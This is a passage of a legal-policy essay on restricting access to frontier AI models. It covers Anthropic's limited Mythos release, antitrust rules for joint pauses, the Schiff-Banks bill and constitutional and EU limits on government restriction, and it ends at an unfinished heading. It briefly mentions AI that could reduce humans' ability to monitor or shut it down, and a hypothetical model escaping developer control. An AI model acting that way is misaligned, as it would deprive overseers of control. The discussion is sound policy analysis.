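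The European Commission had no more success than the banks. Schaefer (2026) reported in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* that the Commission had tried for weeks to get access to Mythos, while OpenAI was sharing its own cybersecurity model with EU authorities and businesses. Schaefer also reported that the White House opposed wider access to Mythos on security grounds, so the choice may not have been entirely Anthropic's. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher quoted in the article, suggested that Anthropic might simply have wanted the best testers and the fewest leaks. He said that Britain's AI Security Institute had a proven record, while the EU's AI Office was "an unknown quantity".

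In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a kind of harm threshold, but a company set it, and applicants had no right of appeal. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 only around September, after months of negotiation and the US export order, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. ENISA could use the model only for defence and did not get the newer version 5.1. In October, Anthropic opened a scheme in which security teams can apply for one of three levels of access.

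### Commercial motives and the security case

*Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*, from the technology business newsletter Stratechery, points out that Anthropic also had commercial reasons to limit access to Mythos. The company was short of computing capacity, and opening the model to flat-fee subscribers would have made the shortage worse. Limiting access also gave competitors fewer chances to distil the model, which would have helped Anthropic keep its prices up. Anthropic had reported that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its earlier models.

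Another suspicion is that the warnings were marketing. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* sympathises with cynics who say so, because Anthropic released Fable, the public version, only two months after calling Mythos too dangerous to release. On June 2, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards good enough for a general release of Mythos-level capabilities. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported Fable's launch a week later. The statement and the launch are compatible if Fable's safeguards worked by blocking a lot of legitimate security work along with the attacks. Even so, the timing gives reason to wonder how firm the June 2 assessment was.

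The security case doesn't depend on Anthropic's motives. By June, its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Anthropic also expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, so defenders had limited time to prepare. Stratechery itself supported using Mythos to fix flaws before criminals could find them. The number of flaws is good evidence that the head start was useful, but it doesn't show that about 50 organisations was the right number or that JPMorganChase needed the model more than Deutsche Bank did.

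A company may withhold a model partly because it is short of chips and partly because it rightly believes the model is dangerous. Mixed motives usually do a company little harm in competition law if it acts alone, but they could ruin its defence if it acts with its rivals.

### When refusing to supply is illegal

Companies can normally choose their customers, but Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits dominant companies from abusing their position. A claimant has to define the market and show that the company dominates it and that its refusal to supply is an abuse.

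José Zapata Sevilla (2024), in *General-Purpose AI Models as Essential Inputs in Downstream Markets*, sets out the strict test from three older European cases, *Magill*, *Bronner* and *IMS*. The input must be indispensable for competing in another market, the refusal to supply it must be likely to eliminate competition there, and there must be no objective justification for refusing. If intellectual property protects the input, the refusal must also have kept a new product off the market. In *Bronner* (1998), a small Austrian newspaper sought access to a larger rival's home-delivery network and lost because it could still sell through the post, shops and kiosks, even if those were less convenient.

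A German bank would have trouble meeting this test because it doesn't compete with Anthropic. Its complaint would be that an American bank got a useful tool first, which is closer to discrimination between customers. Article 102 also covers such discrimination, but again only if the supplier is dominant. A European company that sells code-scanning software would have a somewhat better claim, since Anthropic sells a similar product, Claude Security. But Claude Security ran on Anthropic's public models, which the European company could also use. OpenAI was also offering a rival cybersecurity model in Europe by May, which would make it hard to prove that Mythos was indispensable or that Anthropic was dominant.

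European courts and the Commission have since made the strict test easier to avoid. Zapata Sevilla dates the change to the *Microsoft* case of 2007, and describes later cases that treated similar conduct as another kind of abuse, with a lower standard of proof. In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps in cars. It held that refusing access to a digital platform can be an abuse even if access is not indispensable, as long as the owner did not build the platform solely for its own business. A court might apply the same reasoning to a model that a developer has built for other companies to use.

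The Android Auto judgment also helps a developer with a real safety concern, because it allows a company to refuse access that would compromise its platform's security. In an older, less encouraging case, the nail gun maker Hilti told an EU court in 1991 that it had kept rivals' nails out of its tools for safety reasons. The court replied that dealing with dangerous products was a job for public authorities, not for a dominant company acting on its own initiative. Anthropic could distinguish the case on the ground that it had restricted its own product and not a competitor's. It would still need evidence of the danger, and an explanation of why it trusted one bank and not another with equally good security. It could say that it was unable to vet everyone at once, which might be a good explanation in April but a poor one a year later.

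Zapata Sevilla wants a narrower rule for AI models. Authorities would focus less on whether access is indispensable and more on the company's justification. They would find an abuse only if excluding competition is the sole explanation for the refusal. The main argument is that developers will invest less in new models if they have to share them with competitors. Under this rule, the chip shortage would help Anthropic, because it is an ordinary business reason unrelated to excluding competitors. But almost any developer of a powerful model could describe some danger, so authorities would rarely find a refusal abusive, even if everyone had come to depend on the company's model.

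The proposal borrows from an American case, *Aspen Skiing* (1985). The owner of three of the four ski mountains at Aspen stopped offering a joint lift ticket with the owner of the fourth, and refused to sell lift tickets to that rival even at full retail price. The US Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the larger company because it had given up sales and goodwill to hurt a smaller competitor. In 2004, the Court described *Aspen* as "at or near the outer boundary" of liability for a company acting alone. Anthropic had never supplied Mythos to the banks it left out, so a claim under American law would be weaker than the one in *Aspen*.

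### Why an agreement between rivals is different

If one company withholds a model for a bad reason, its customers can go to a competitor, and the fear of losing them limits how long it will wait. An agreement between the leading developers removes that limit. Similar pressure is why people who worry about AI safety want an agreement, since a company that pauses alone just lets another take the lead. Anthropic has said it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

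Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains why an agreement between AI companies to withhold models may break US antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under a "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, as illegal "per se", without hearing any justification. An agreement not to release a model until next year could easily look like an agreement to limit output.

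Felstead shows how the legal risk grows with the strength of the commitment. In a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it, and the others stop work on similar models until somebody has dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, the risk is low because they have no agreement. A contract between the companies is much riskier. Separate contracts with a shared auditor fall in between, though one company's failed test would still stop another's product. The features that would make a pause reliable, such as verification and penalties for leaving, are also good evidence of an agreement.

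Safety may not be a defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978, the National Society of Professional Engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI developers, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would mostly fall on people who were never their customers. But a company that loses pays three times the damage it caused, so its lawyers may advise against testing this in court. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that a lawsuit filed in September already accuses the four companies of coordinating a slowdown at the expense of paying subscribers.

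EU law is a little more permissive. Article 101 of the treaty also prohibits agreements that limit production, but it exempts those that bring real improvements, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict no more than necessary and leave some competition in place. Developers could argue that a safer model is an improvement. They would have to judge for themselves whether their agreement met all four conditions, and could be fined heavily if they were wrong.

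### The Schiff-Banks bill

U.S. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (S. 5105) on July 23, 2026. PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026) lists it as referred to the Judiciary Committee, and AIP records a House companion bill with cosponsors from both parties. Senators also tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

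The bill would let companies share information and help each other with six listed risks, and would also let them jointly delay or limit a model because of one. The list covers the potential for AI to:

- fall into the hands of a hostile state, through theft, distillation or other means, or be developed by one, in a way that significantly threatens national security
- substantially help someone to make or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon
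- disrupt critical infrastructure, with a significant effect on security, public health or safety
- substantially reduce the ability of developers, users or officials to monitor, control or shut it down
- improve itself, or help other AI to do so, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the dangers above
- be vulnerable to unauthorised access that creates a substantial risk of any of the other five, or that benefits a hostile state

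Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, by writers who advised the bill's sponsors, explains why limited releases like Mythos's might need coordination. Suppose three American companies have similar models and two of them restrict access. A Chinese company can still distil the third company's model, so the other two achieve very little by restricting theirs. The head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from even discussing how to counter distillation.

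The list is closed but permissive. The FRONTIER Act would require the Commerce Secretary to find an imminent catastrophic risk before restricting a model. Under S. 5105, companies could delay one over a "potential" for harm, with no minimum harm, no deadline and no requirement that the danger be imminent. The difference is partly justified because companies agree to the delay, whereas a government order is imposed on them, but the customers who lose access don't agree to either.

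The main limit is that the companies must act for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing listed risks, though the bill allows "not more than an insubstantial part" of the action to have another purpose. If three developers delay their models for six months to build a filter, and the filter is ready after four, a customer could argue that the last two months served some other purpose and that a third of the delay is more than an insubstantial part. An email saying that the delay would ease a chip shortage or keep prices high would hurt the companies' case even more. They could reply that welcoming a side effect is different from acting to achieve it. If Anthropic had agreed the Mythos restriction with its rivals, though, opposing lawyers could have used Stratechery's list of commercial motives to start building a case that the restriction had another purpose.

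Before the delay begins, the companies must send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice that describes the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They don't need approval or have to observe a waiting period. The notice makes it harder for the companies to invent a safety reason after somebody sues. But the bill exempts the notice from disclosure under freedom of information law, so customers might never learn which danger the companies cited.

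If somebody does sue, the companies must prove that they more likely than not acted in good faith and with an exclusive purpose. Normally the person who claims an agreement is illegal has to prove it. Putting the burden on the companies makes sense here because they hold the test results and emails.

The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop a delay that violates antitrust law. The bill would not protect companies from such an order if they failed to prove their purpose, or if the Attorney General showed that the delay was "reasonably likely" to increase the listed risks overall. For example, delaying a model that finds flaws in hospital software might leave hospitals vulnerable to criminals who already have a similar tool. As the bill is worded, companies that had acted in good faith would have to end the delay but would still be protected from damages.

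This compares one security risk with another. It excludes the harm that the delay does to customers through higher prices or slower medical research. If a two-year delay reduced the risk of a cyberattack very slightly and did the public great harm, the Attorney General could not use that harm to defeat the exemption.

### What the Latta amendment would change

Representative Bob Latta, who later helped lead the House companion bill, proposed an earlier version in June. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) has the same structure and burden of proof but differs in several clauses, and neither text is law.

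| Clause | Schiff-Banks bill | Latta amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Joint delays | Companies may "coordinate or enter into agreements" | Companies may exchange information or help for "coordinating strategies" |
| Exclusive purpose | Looks at the purpose of the action | Looks at the use of the information or help |
| Weapons; loss of oversight | Same wording | Same wording |
| Infrastructure | Effects on security, public health or safety | Adds "national economic security" |
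| Self-improving AI | "Substantial risk" of any of the four dangers listed before it | "Reasonable risk" of the weapons, infrastructure or oversight dangers |
| Hostile states | Mentions distillation | Doesn't mention distillation |
| Unauthorised access | Substantial risk of any of the other five, or benefit to a hostile state | Leaves the hostile-state item out of the five, but keeps benefit to a hostile state |
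| Written notice | To the head of the Antitrust Division | To the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) |
| End of protection | A court finds that the companies haven't proved their purpose, or that overall risk would probably rise | The Attorney General or FTC determines that they are acting in bad faith or being unreasonably anticompetitive |

The words "national economic security" in Latta's text matter when an attack on infrastructure causes large financial losses but injures nobody. If a model could help criminals shut down card payments for two days, Latta's text would clearly allow developers to delay it. Under the Senate bill, they would have to argue that lost trade is a matter of "security", and a judge might notice that the sponsors had left out the words that would have settled the point. Latta's wording also makes pretexts easier. Developers short of chips might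 claim that releasing a popular model would overload the country's data centres and damage the economy. A court would probably recognise this as a pretext, but the argument would be harder to make under the Senate bill.

"Reasonable risk" is an awkward phrase, because the ban on "unreasonable risk" in California's SB 1047 suggests that a reasonable risk is one worth taking. Latta presumably meant a risk that a reasonable person would take seriously. Suppose testers see a 2% chance that a model, by improving itself, will escape its developer's control. That would probably meet Latta's standard. Under the Senate bill, a customer could argue that 2% isn't substantial, and the developers would reply that it is when the possible harm is so severe. Evidence about self-improvement may well be thin until it is too late, which is an argument for the lower standard. But developers already use their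 models to speed up AI research, so a "reasonable" risk standard could let them jointly delay almost any frontier model. Under a "substantial" risk standard, they would at least have to defend an estimate of the risk.

The word "distilled" makes a limited difference, because both texts treat distillation through unauthorised access as a danger when a hostile state benefits. The Senate wording would also cover a state-controlled company that distilled a model through an account it was allowed to have. The Senate bill's item on self-improving AI refers back to the hostile-state item, so, unlike Latta's text, it also covers a self-improving model that such a state might steal.

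The differences outside the list may matter more. Latta's text protects exchanging information to coordinate a delay, but a customer could argue that it doesn't protect the delay itself. The Senate bill removes that doubt by mentioning agreements. Latta's test of purpose also applies only to what companies do with the information or help they exchange. Companies could use test results purely for safety and still extend a delay for profit. The Senate bill's test would be more likely to catch this because it covers the whole action.

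The Latta proposal would give the Attorney General and the FTC much more power. They could consider harm to competition, which is better than comparing security risks alone. But if either "determines" that companies are acting unreasonably, the companies lose the exemption and customers can sue them for triple damages. Few companies would delay a dangerous model if an official who disliked them could expose them to such lawsuits. The Senate bill requires the government to convince a judge, and a good compromise would let the judge consider harm to customers as well.

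### Cartels and incumbents

Supporters of the bill say that its safeguards would make it hard to disguise a cartel as a safety measure. The list of risks would rule out some excuses, such as the 1978 engineers' argument that competition lowers quality, or an argument by AI companies that cheaper models should be delayed because they give worse answers. It would rule out much less for the most capable models. Any model that writes good code has some potential to help with an offensive cyber weapon, so developers could nearly always name a listed risk. The burden of proof and the exclusive-purpose condition would do more than the list to stop a cartel.

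Critics see exemptions from competition law for AI companies as an attempt to protect those already ahead. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse, and the Trump administration called it "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The Senate bill is narrower than the broad exemption Law360 describes. Its list of supporters doesn't show whether the critics are right. Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) lists Google, but also Encode, the advocacy group that criticised Anthropic's draft bill for giving developers too much protection.

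The bill protects agreements to limit the "development" or "training" of "artificial intelligence", and does not limit this to the companies' own models. Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent out much of the computing power that smaller developers need. They could agree not to rent it to a newcomer whose model they considered unsafe, and claim the exemption. This weakens one reply to the critics, which is that an agreement binds only the companies that join it, so a newcomer could keep working and catch up while the leaders paused. That reply would be persuasive if the bill covered only the companies' own models.

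The sponsors' summary says that boycotts, price-fixing and dividing up markets would remain illegal, but the clause in the bill that keeps them illegal applies only to sharing information and help, not to joint delays. The drafters may have limited it because a joint decision to sell only to trusted customers looks a lot like a boycott. The cloud companies would still have to prove that safety was their exclusive purpose, and they might fail, but by then the newcomer could be out of business.

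Some critics would prefer no exemption. *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a debate published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, includes the argument that existing law can already recognise genuine, narrow safety cooperation. This is fairly plausible for sharing information about threats, which Just Security also presumes is partly legal today. It is less plausible for joint delays, given how courts treat limits on output and how they treated the engineers.

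A narrower exemption would answer most of the objection about incumbents. Congress could protect only agreements about the companies' own models and extend the ban on boycotts to cover everyone else's. It could also make each delay expire after a set period, such as 90 days, unless the companies sent a new notice with new evidence, and require the notices to be published with sensitive details removed. Customers and smaller rivals could then see which danger the companies had cited and whether they kept citing it after it had passed.

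## What courts require of a definition

A developer whose model the government has restricted can ask a court to cancel the order or strike down the statute behind it. By early December 2026, no court in the United States or the EU appeared to have ruled on whether a government may restrict public access to a frontier model. Older cases suggest that American judges would accept a very broad definition of the public interest if the rest of the statute made its purpose clear. A developer in the United States would therefore usually do better to challenge how officials used the power than to challenge the definition. European courts require the law itself to be more precise.

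### The intelligible principle

The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, which can't hand it to anyone else. Congress can let an agency work out the details of a law, but the law must contain an "intelligible principle" (a phrase from a 1928 decision) to guide the agency. Judges check whether the law makes clear what policy the agency must pursue and where its authority ends.

The Supreme Court has struck down only two statutes for delegating power without an "intelligible principle" to guide its use, both in 1935. One let the President ban certain shipments of oil, with no guidance on when or why to do so. The other let him approve "codes of fair competition" for almost any industry, with little guidance beyond the aim of reviving the economy. The oil statute is the closer precedent for AI because it also let the government keep a product off the market.

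Courts have upheld broad terms when the rest of the statute explained them. The Communications Act lets the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) license radio stations when doing so serves the "public interest, convenience, and necessity". In *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1943), radio networks challenged FCC rules against contracts that gave a network too much control over a station. They argued that the phrase was too vague to guide the agency. The Court upheld the rules because the Act's purpose and context showed what the phrase meant. Frequencies were scarce, and the FCC's job was to see that the public got good use out of them.

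The Supreme Court took the same approach in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), which concerned a fund that subsidises phone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Phone companies must pay into the fund, and the statute sets no maximum, requiring only that the payments be "sufficient". A non-profit group argued that Congress had to set a number. The Court disagreed 6–3, because "sufficient" means enough but no more than necessary. The statute also specifies whom the fund should help and what kinds of service it can pay for.

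Suppose Congress passed a law with one sentence: "The Secretary of Commerce may restrict access to any AI model when the public interest requires it." The law would look a lot like the oil statute, because a judge would have no purposes, findings or other clauses to show what "public interest" meant. It would be at real risk of being struck down, especially since the Court expects more guidance when a power affects the whole economy. The same sentence would probably survive in an act whose stated purpose was to prevent severe harm from cyberattacks and weapons. That purpose would also limit the Secretary's power, because the Court has long held that "public interest" in a regulatory statute refers to that statute's purposes and not to the general welfare. The Secretary could not, for example, suspend a model for putting translators out of work.

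The 2025 decision also suggests that Congress doesn't need to specify a casualty figure, and that a figure alone would not be enough. The majority noted that a law letting the FCC raise up to $5 trillion would hardly limit the agency, despite containing a number. A law letting the Secretary suspend up to ten models a year for any reason would have the same defect. The Court also accepted that the services the fund supports could "evolve" with technology, because the criteria for choosing them stayed the same. This suggests that Congress could let an agency update a list of dangerous capabilities under fixed criteria.

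For national security, the limits may be looser still. Justice Kavanaugh, who joined the majority, wrote separately that the rule plays an even smaller role there because the President has his own constitutional powers. He cited a 1794 law that let the President stop ships from leaving port "whenever, in his opinion, the public safety shall so require". That is about as minimal as a public-interest test can get, although it applied only while Congress was out of session. Lower courts don't have to follow Kavanaugh's separate opinion.

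### Major powers and old statutes

Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, suggests that the Court has lost interest in tightening the intelligible-principle rule because it has found other ways to restrain agencies. One is the major questions doctrine, under which an agency that claims a power of great economic or political importance must show that Congress clearly gave it that power. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court held that the old phrase "best system of emission reduction" did not let the Environmental Protection Agency push power companies from coal to other energy sources.

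The two rules can lead to different results. The one-sentence AI law would easily pass the major questions test because it clearly gives the Secretary the power, but it might give away more power than Congress is allowed to.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine the constitutional limits on licensing AI models. They favour restricting dangerous models, but they have no doubt that a federal approval scheme would raise a major question, and they find no existing statute clear enough to authorise such a scheme. President Biden's 2023 order relied on the Defense Production Act, which they consider a poor basis for keeping a product from the public because its purpose is to help the government secure supplies for defence.

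This objection can apply to both hosted services and published weights, because it depends on how much power an agency claims and under which statute. It is strongest against a general licensing scheme based on an old law and weaker against an order to one company. The June 12 order fell between the two, because it named only Anthropic, but if answering a foreigner's question counts as an export, the same statute could cover almost every AI service on the internet. A new statute such as the FRONTIER Act would mostly remove the objection.

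The Commerce Department can't assume that citing a foreign danger removes the need for clear authority. The government's best argument used to be that the major questions doctrine doesn't apply to foreign threats, and Justice Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the Court had never applied it to national security or foreign policy. But in February 2026, the Court held 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that an emergency-powers statute did not authorise the President's tariffs. Three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine, and the other three thought ordinary interpretation was enough.

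### Vagueness

A law can also be too vague for the people who have to obey it. Due process requires fair notice of what a law forbids and standards clear enough to prevent arbitrary enforcement. In 2012, the Supreme Court threw out FCC orders against two television networks over brief swearing and nudity because the agency had changed its policy after the programmes were broadcast. The Court had upheld the "public interest" standard in 1943, but the FCC still had to tell broadcasters beforehand what it would punish.

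Judges tolerate more vagueness in business regulation than in criminal law or laws about speech, partly because a company can ask its regulator for guidance. An objection that the law is too vague is therefore fairly weak against an order to suspend a hosted model. The developer may not understand why it received the order, but it knows what to switch off and faces no penalty for what it did before the order.

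The objection is stronger when developers must apply a standard themselves and face punishment if they guess wrong. California's vetoed bill and New York's original act both contained such a standard, a ban on releasing a model with an "unreasonable risk". This kind of rule is most dangerous for a company that publishes its model's weights, because it can't take them back if officials later say it misjudged the risk. Companies may also be unsure whether a law covers them at all. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that if a law left "frontier model" undefined, cautious companies would comply when they didn't have to and others would break the law by accident.

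The bill to ban superintelligence would probably face the strongest vagueness challenge, because it combines the phrase "could lead to" with prison sentences of up to 20 years. The government could answer that the penalties cover only intentional or reckless violations, and judges treat such a requirement as making a vague law less unfair. The requirement would help less if the law did not make clear which risk a developer must disregard to be reckless.

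### Speech and published weights

Courts are most suspicious of a prior restraint, an order that stops speech before anyone hears it. The government tried to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers in 1971 and lost because it had not met the heavy burden of justifying such an order. Under a standard from that case, the government must show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. A judge blocked a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb in 1979, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material.

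It is unclear whether publishing a model's weights counts as speech. Mark and Scher think it probably doesn't, because weights are numbers that instruct a machine and nobody uses them to discuss ideas. They consider training code more likely to qualify, since engineers write it for each other to read. In 1999, a federal appeals court held that licensing rules for an encryption program's source code were an unlawful prior restraint, but it later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and no final ruling followed. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) treats the status of weights as unsettled and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system for them anyway. That seems prudent, because a court could strike down the whole system if it lacked these protections, and Congress would lose little by adding them.

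People use a hosted model's answers to read and write, so the answers are closer to speech than the model's weights are. But an order can suspend a chatbot without targeting any message. In January 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that would shut TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. The justices accepted that Congress wanted to keep Americans' data from China, a concern unrelated to what users said. Courts would probably treat an order based on a model's ability to break into computers similarly, particularly if the model carries out the break-ins itself as an agent.

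The government's case is harder to make when the danger comes from the text a model produces, such as instructions for making a nerve agent. A judge might then apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a restriction narrowly tailored to it. Mark and Scher think the government could still win. They cite a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving terrorist groups even training in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that an attack was near. An order restricting a model because of the political views in its output would almost certainly fail.

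Governments may sometimes require a licence even for protected speech. According to Mark and Scher, the licensing law must then set clear standards, require prompt decisions, allow court review and make the government justify a refusal. A bare public-interest test would fail the first condition, so a definition that satisfies the intelligible-principle rule could still be unlawful in a law that licenses speech. The 1943 radio case would do little to defend such a test, because the Court rejected the networks' free-speech claim on the ground that there weren't enough frequencies for everyone, and no similar shortage prevents people from publishing models.

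The FRONTIER Act meets these conditions better. Its weak point is the provisional order, but even that could be challenged immediately on free-speech grounds.

### Suspension without a hearing

Due process also normally entitles people to a hearing before the government takes something from them. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), officials had stopped a man's disability benefits without first giving him a hearing. The Supreme Court upheld the procedure after weighing the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake and how far extra safeguards would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the burden of those safeguards.

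To have a right to a hearing, a developer must first have something that the law protects. Mark and Scher cite a 1972 case in which a professor on a one-year contract had no right to a hearing when the university didn't renew it, because he had hoped for renewal but was not entitled to it. A company that sells access to a hosted model has contracts and income to lose, but a company that has only planned a model has a much weaker claim. Mark and Scher advise Congress to state exactly when an entitlement begins. Customers may have no claim. In 1980, the Court held that nursing home residents had no right to a hearing before the government cut off payments to their home, because their loss was indirect. By the same reasoning, hospitals that depend on the flaw-finding model could not insist on a hearing before the Secretary suspended it.

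This example uses invented numbers to show how the balance might work for the developer. Suppose the Secretary wants to suspend that model at once and hold a hearing 30 days later. The suspension would cost $20 million a day, or $600 million in all. There is a 30% chance that the Secretary is wrong about the danger. If the Secretary is right, each day of continued access brings a 0.1% chance of an attack costing $10 billion. The table compares two kinds of advance protection, counting only the losses from mistaken suspensions, as the *Mathews* test does.

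| | One day to reply in writing | Full hearing after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes prevented | A third | All |
| Wrongful loss avoided | ⅓ × 30% × $600 million = $60 million | 30% × $600 million = $180 million |
| Expected damage while the model stays available | 70% × 0.1% × $10 billion = $7 million | 30 × $7 million = $210 million |
| Result | Let the developer reply first | Suspend first |

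Judges don't do this arithmetic, but the example shows that there may be time for a short reply even when a danger is too urgent for a full hearing. If an attack were already under way and the daily chance of disaster were 5%, one more day of access would cost $350 million in expected damage, and the Secretary could reasonably act without hearing from anyone.

Mark and Scher expect courts to allow a suspension without a prior hearing in a real emergency, citing decisions that let officials seize diseased food and enemy property before hearing objections. They are right that uncontrollable AI would be far more dangerous than bad food, but they leave out the risk of error. An inspector can usually see or test whether meat is rotten, whereas experts disagreed in June about whether Fable's jailbreak added any danger. A quick reply from the developer is more valuable when the evidence is uncertain.

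The developer would also have a strong claim to a prompt hearing after the suspension. In the example, each extra day of suspension adds $6 million in expected wrongful loss. An emergency justifies acting before a hearing, but it is rarely a good reason for officials to take another month to defend their decision.

### How far judges defer on national security

The AI rulings closest to this question concern what the Pentagon may buy. Anthropic's contracts prohibited using its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic accept all lawful uses, and the company refused. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in a court brief, so two courts reviewed largely the same dispute.

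The courts reached opposite results. In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) ruled for Anthropic. The judge agreed that courts owe the government deference on national security, but found that only one of the government's reasons was specific to Anthropic. The department had said it could no longer trust the company, citing the company's criticism in the press. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the judge called the designation "unlawful retaliation".

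In September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation 2–1. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as finding "ample support" for the department's conclusion that Claude posed a national-security risk. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the court had earlier weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war.

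A restriction on public access would change that comparison. The government has wide freedom to choose its suppliers, and Anthropic could still sell to everyone else. An order like the one in June takes a product away from hospitals, businesses and individuals, so the harm is no longer contained. But judges would probably still hesitate to second-guess a classified assessment of what foreign spies could do with a model.

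Export law limits court review even further, because it exempts the Commerce Department from ordinary review of an agency's reasons under the Administrative Procedure Act. A developer can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or that officials acted wholly outside the statute. The Supreme Court said in 2025 that the second kind of claim rarely succeeds, comparing it to a Hail Mary pass in football.

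The exemption could also affect who decides what "export" means. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Court held that judges must interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to agencies, but it based that ruling on the Administrative Procedure Act. A developer would say that interpreting the law is a judge's job even where that Act doesn't apply, which seems right. The government would answer that misreading a statute is not enough to put officials wholly outside their authority.

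As a result, a developer might find it easier to prove that officials had a bad motive than that their reasons were weak. Retaliation for criticism violates the First Amendment, so the exemption doesn't bar the claim, and the California case shows that it can succeed when officials have put their anger in writing. If they have written down very little, the developer has less evidence. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* reports that a watchdog group has sued for records of the government's frontier-model reviews. Those records could show what standard officials applied, though the suit doesn't challenge any restriction.

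### Legal certainty and genuine threats in Europe

The leading European judgment, *Église de scientologie* (2000), concerned a French law that required foreign investors to get advance approval if their investment might threaten public policy or public security. The law didn't explain when an investment would pose such a threat. The EU's Court of Justice held that the law was too imprecise, because investors could not tell in which circumstances they needed approval and so could not know the extent of their rights and obligations. The court was applying the principle of legal certainty, under which people must be able to foresee how a law will apply to them.

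The Court also held that a member state can rely on public security only if there is "a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society". It has applied this test strictly. In 2023, it ruled against Hungary, which had blocked the foreign takeover of a quarry company to protect local supplies of gravel, sand and clay. The Court did not consider those supplies a fundamental interest of society.

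Suppose Spain barred its residents from using the flaw-finding model, which a company based in Ireland provides. Protecting hospitals or the power grid would almost certainly count as a fundamental interest, but Spain would still need evidence that the model seriously threatened them. A general worry that criminals use such tools would not be enough. A Spanish law that allowed such bans whenever "the public interest" required them would probably fail for the same reason as the French one. An American court reviewing a similar statute might find the missing detail in the statute's purpose.

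The genuine-threat test limits member states that obstruct trade with each other, so it doesn't apply directly to the European Commission when it restricts a model under the AI Act. The Commission must still respect legal certainty, and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights requires any limit on the freedom to conduct a business to be "provided for by law" and proportionate. The Act defines systemic risk in general terms, but EU courts accept such terms if a careful company can foresee how they will apply, with expert advice if necessary. The Code of Practice makes this fairly easy to foresee for the four risks it specifies. A developer would have a stronger argument that it couldn't foresee a restriction if the Commission withdrew its model over an unusual harm to "society as a whole" that no guidance had mentioned.

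European judges also check the facts behind security decisions. In 2013, the Court of Justice refused to restore an EU order that had frozen the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman suspected of supporting terrorism. It held that at least one of the reasons for such an order must be specific and rest on a sufficiently solid factual basis, and found that the EU had produced no evidence for the allegations against him. Courts give the Commission more leeway on complex technical questions, such as how to interpret a capability test, but they would still expect to see the test. Lutnick's letter of June 12, which apparently stated a finding without the supporting facts, would probably not have met this standard.

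## Broad or narrow: the arguments and four test cases

Courts would probably uphold a fairly wide range of definitions, so legislators still have to decide how broad to make theirs. A broad definition of the public interest leads officials to restrict some harmless models, while a narrow one leaves some harmful models unrestricted. With the same officials and evidence, changing the wording usually reduces one kind of mistake only by increasing the other. Better tests of what a model can do would reduce both.

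### Rules and standards

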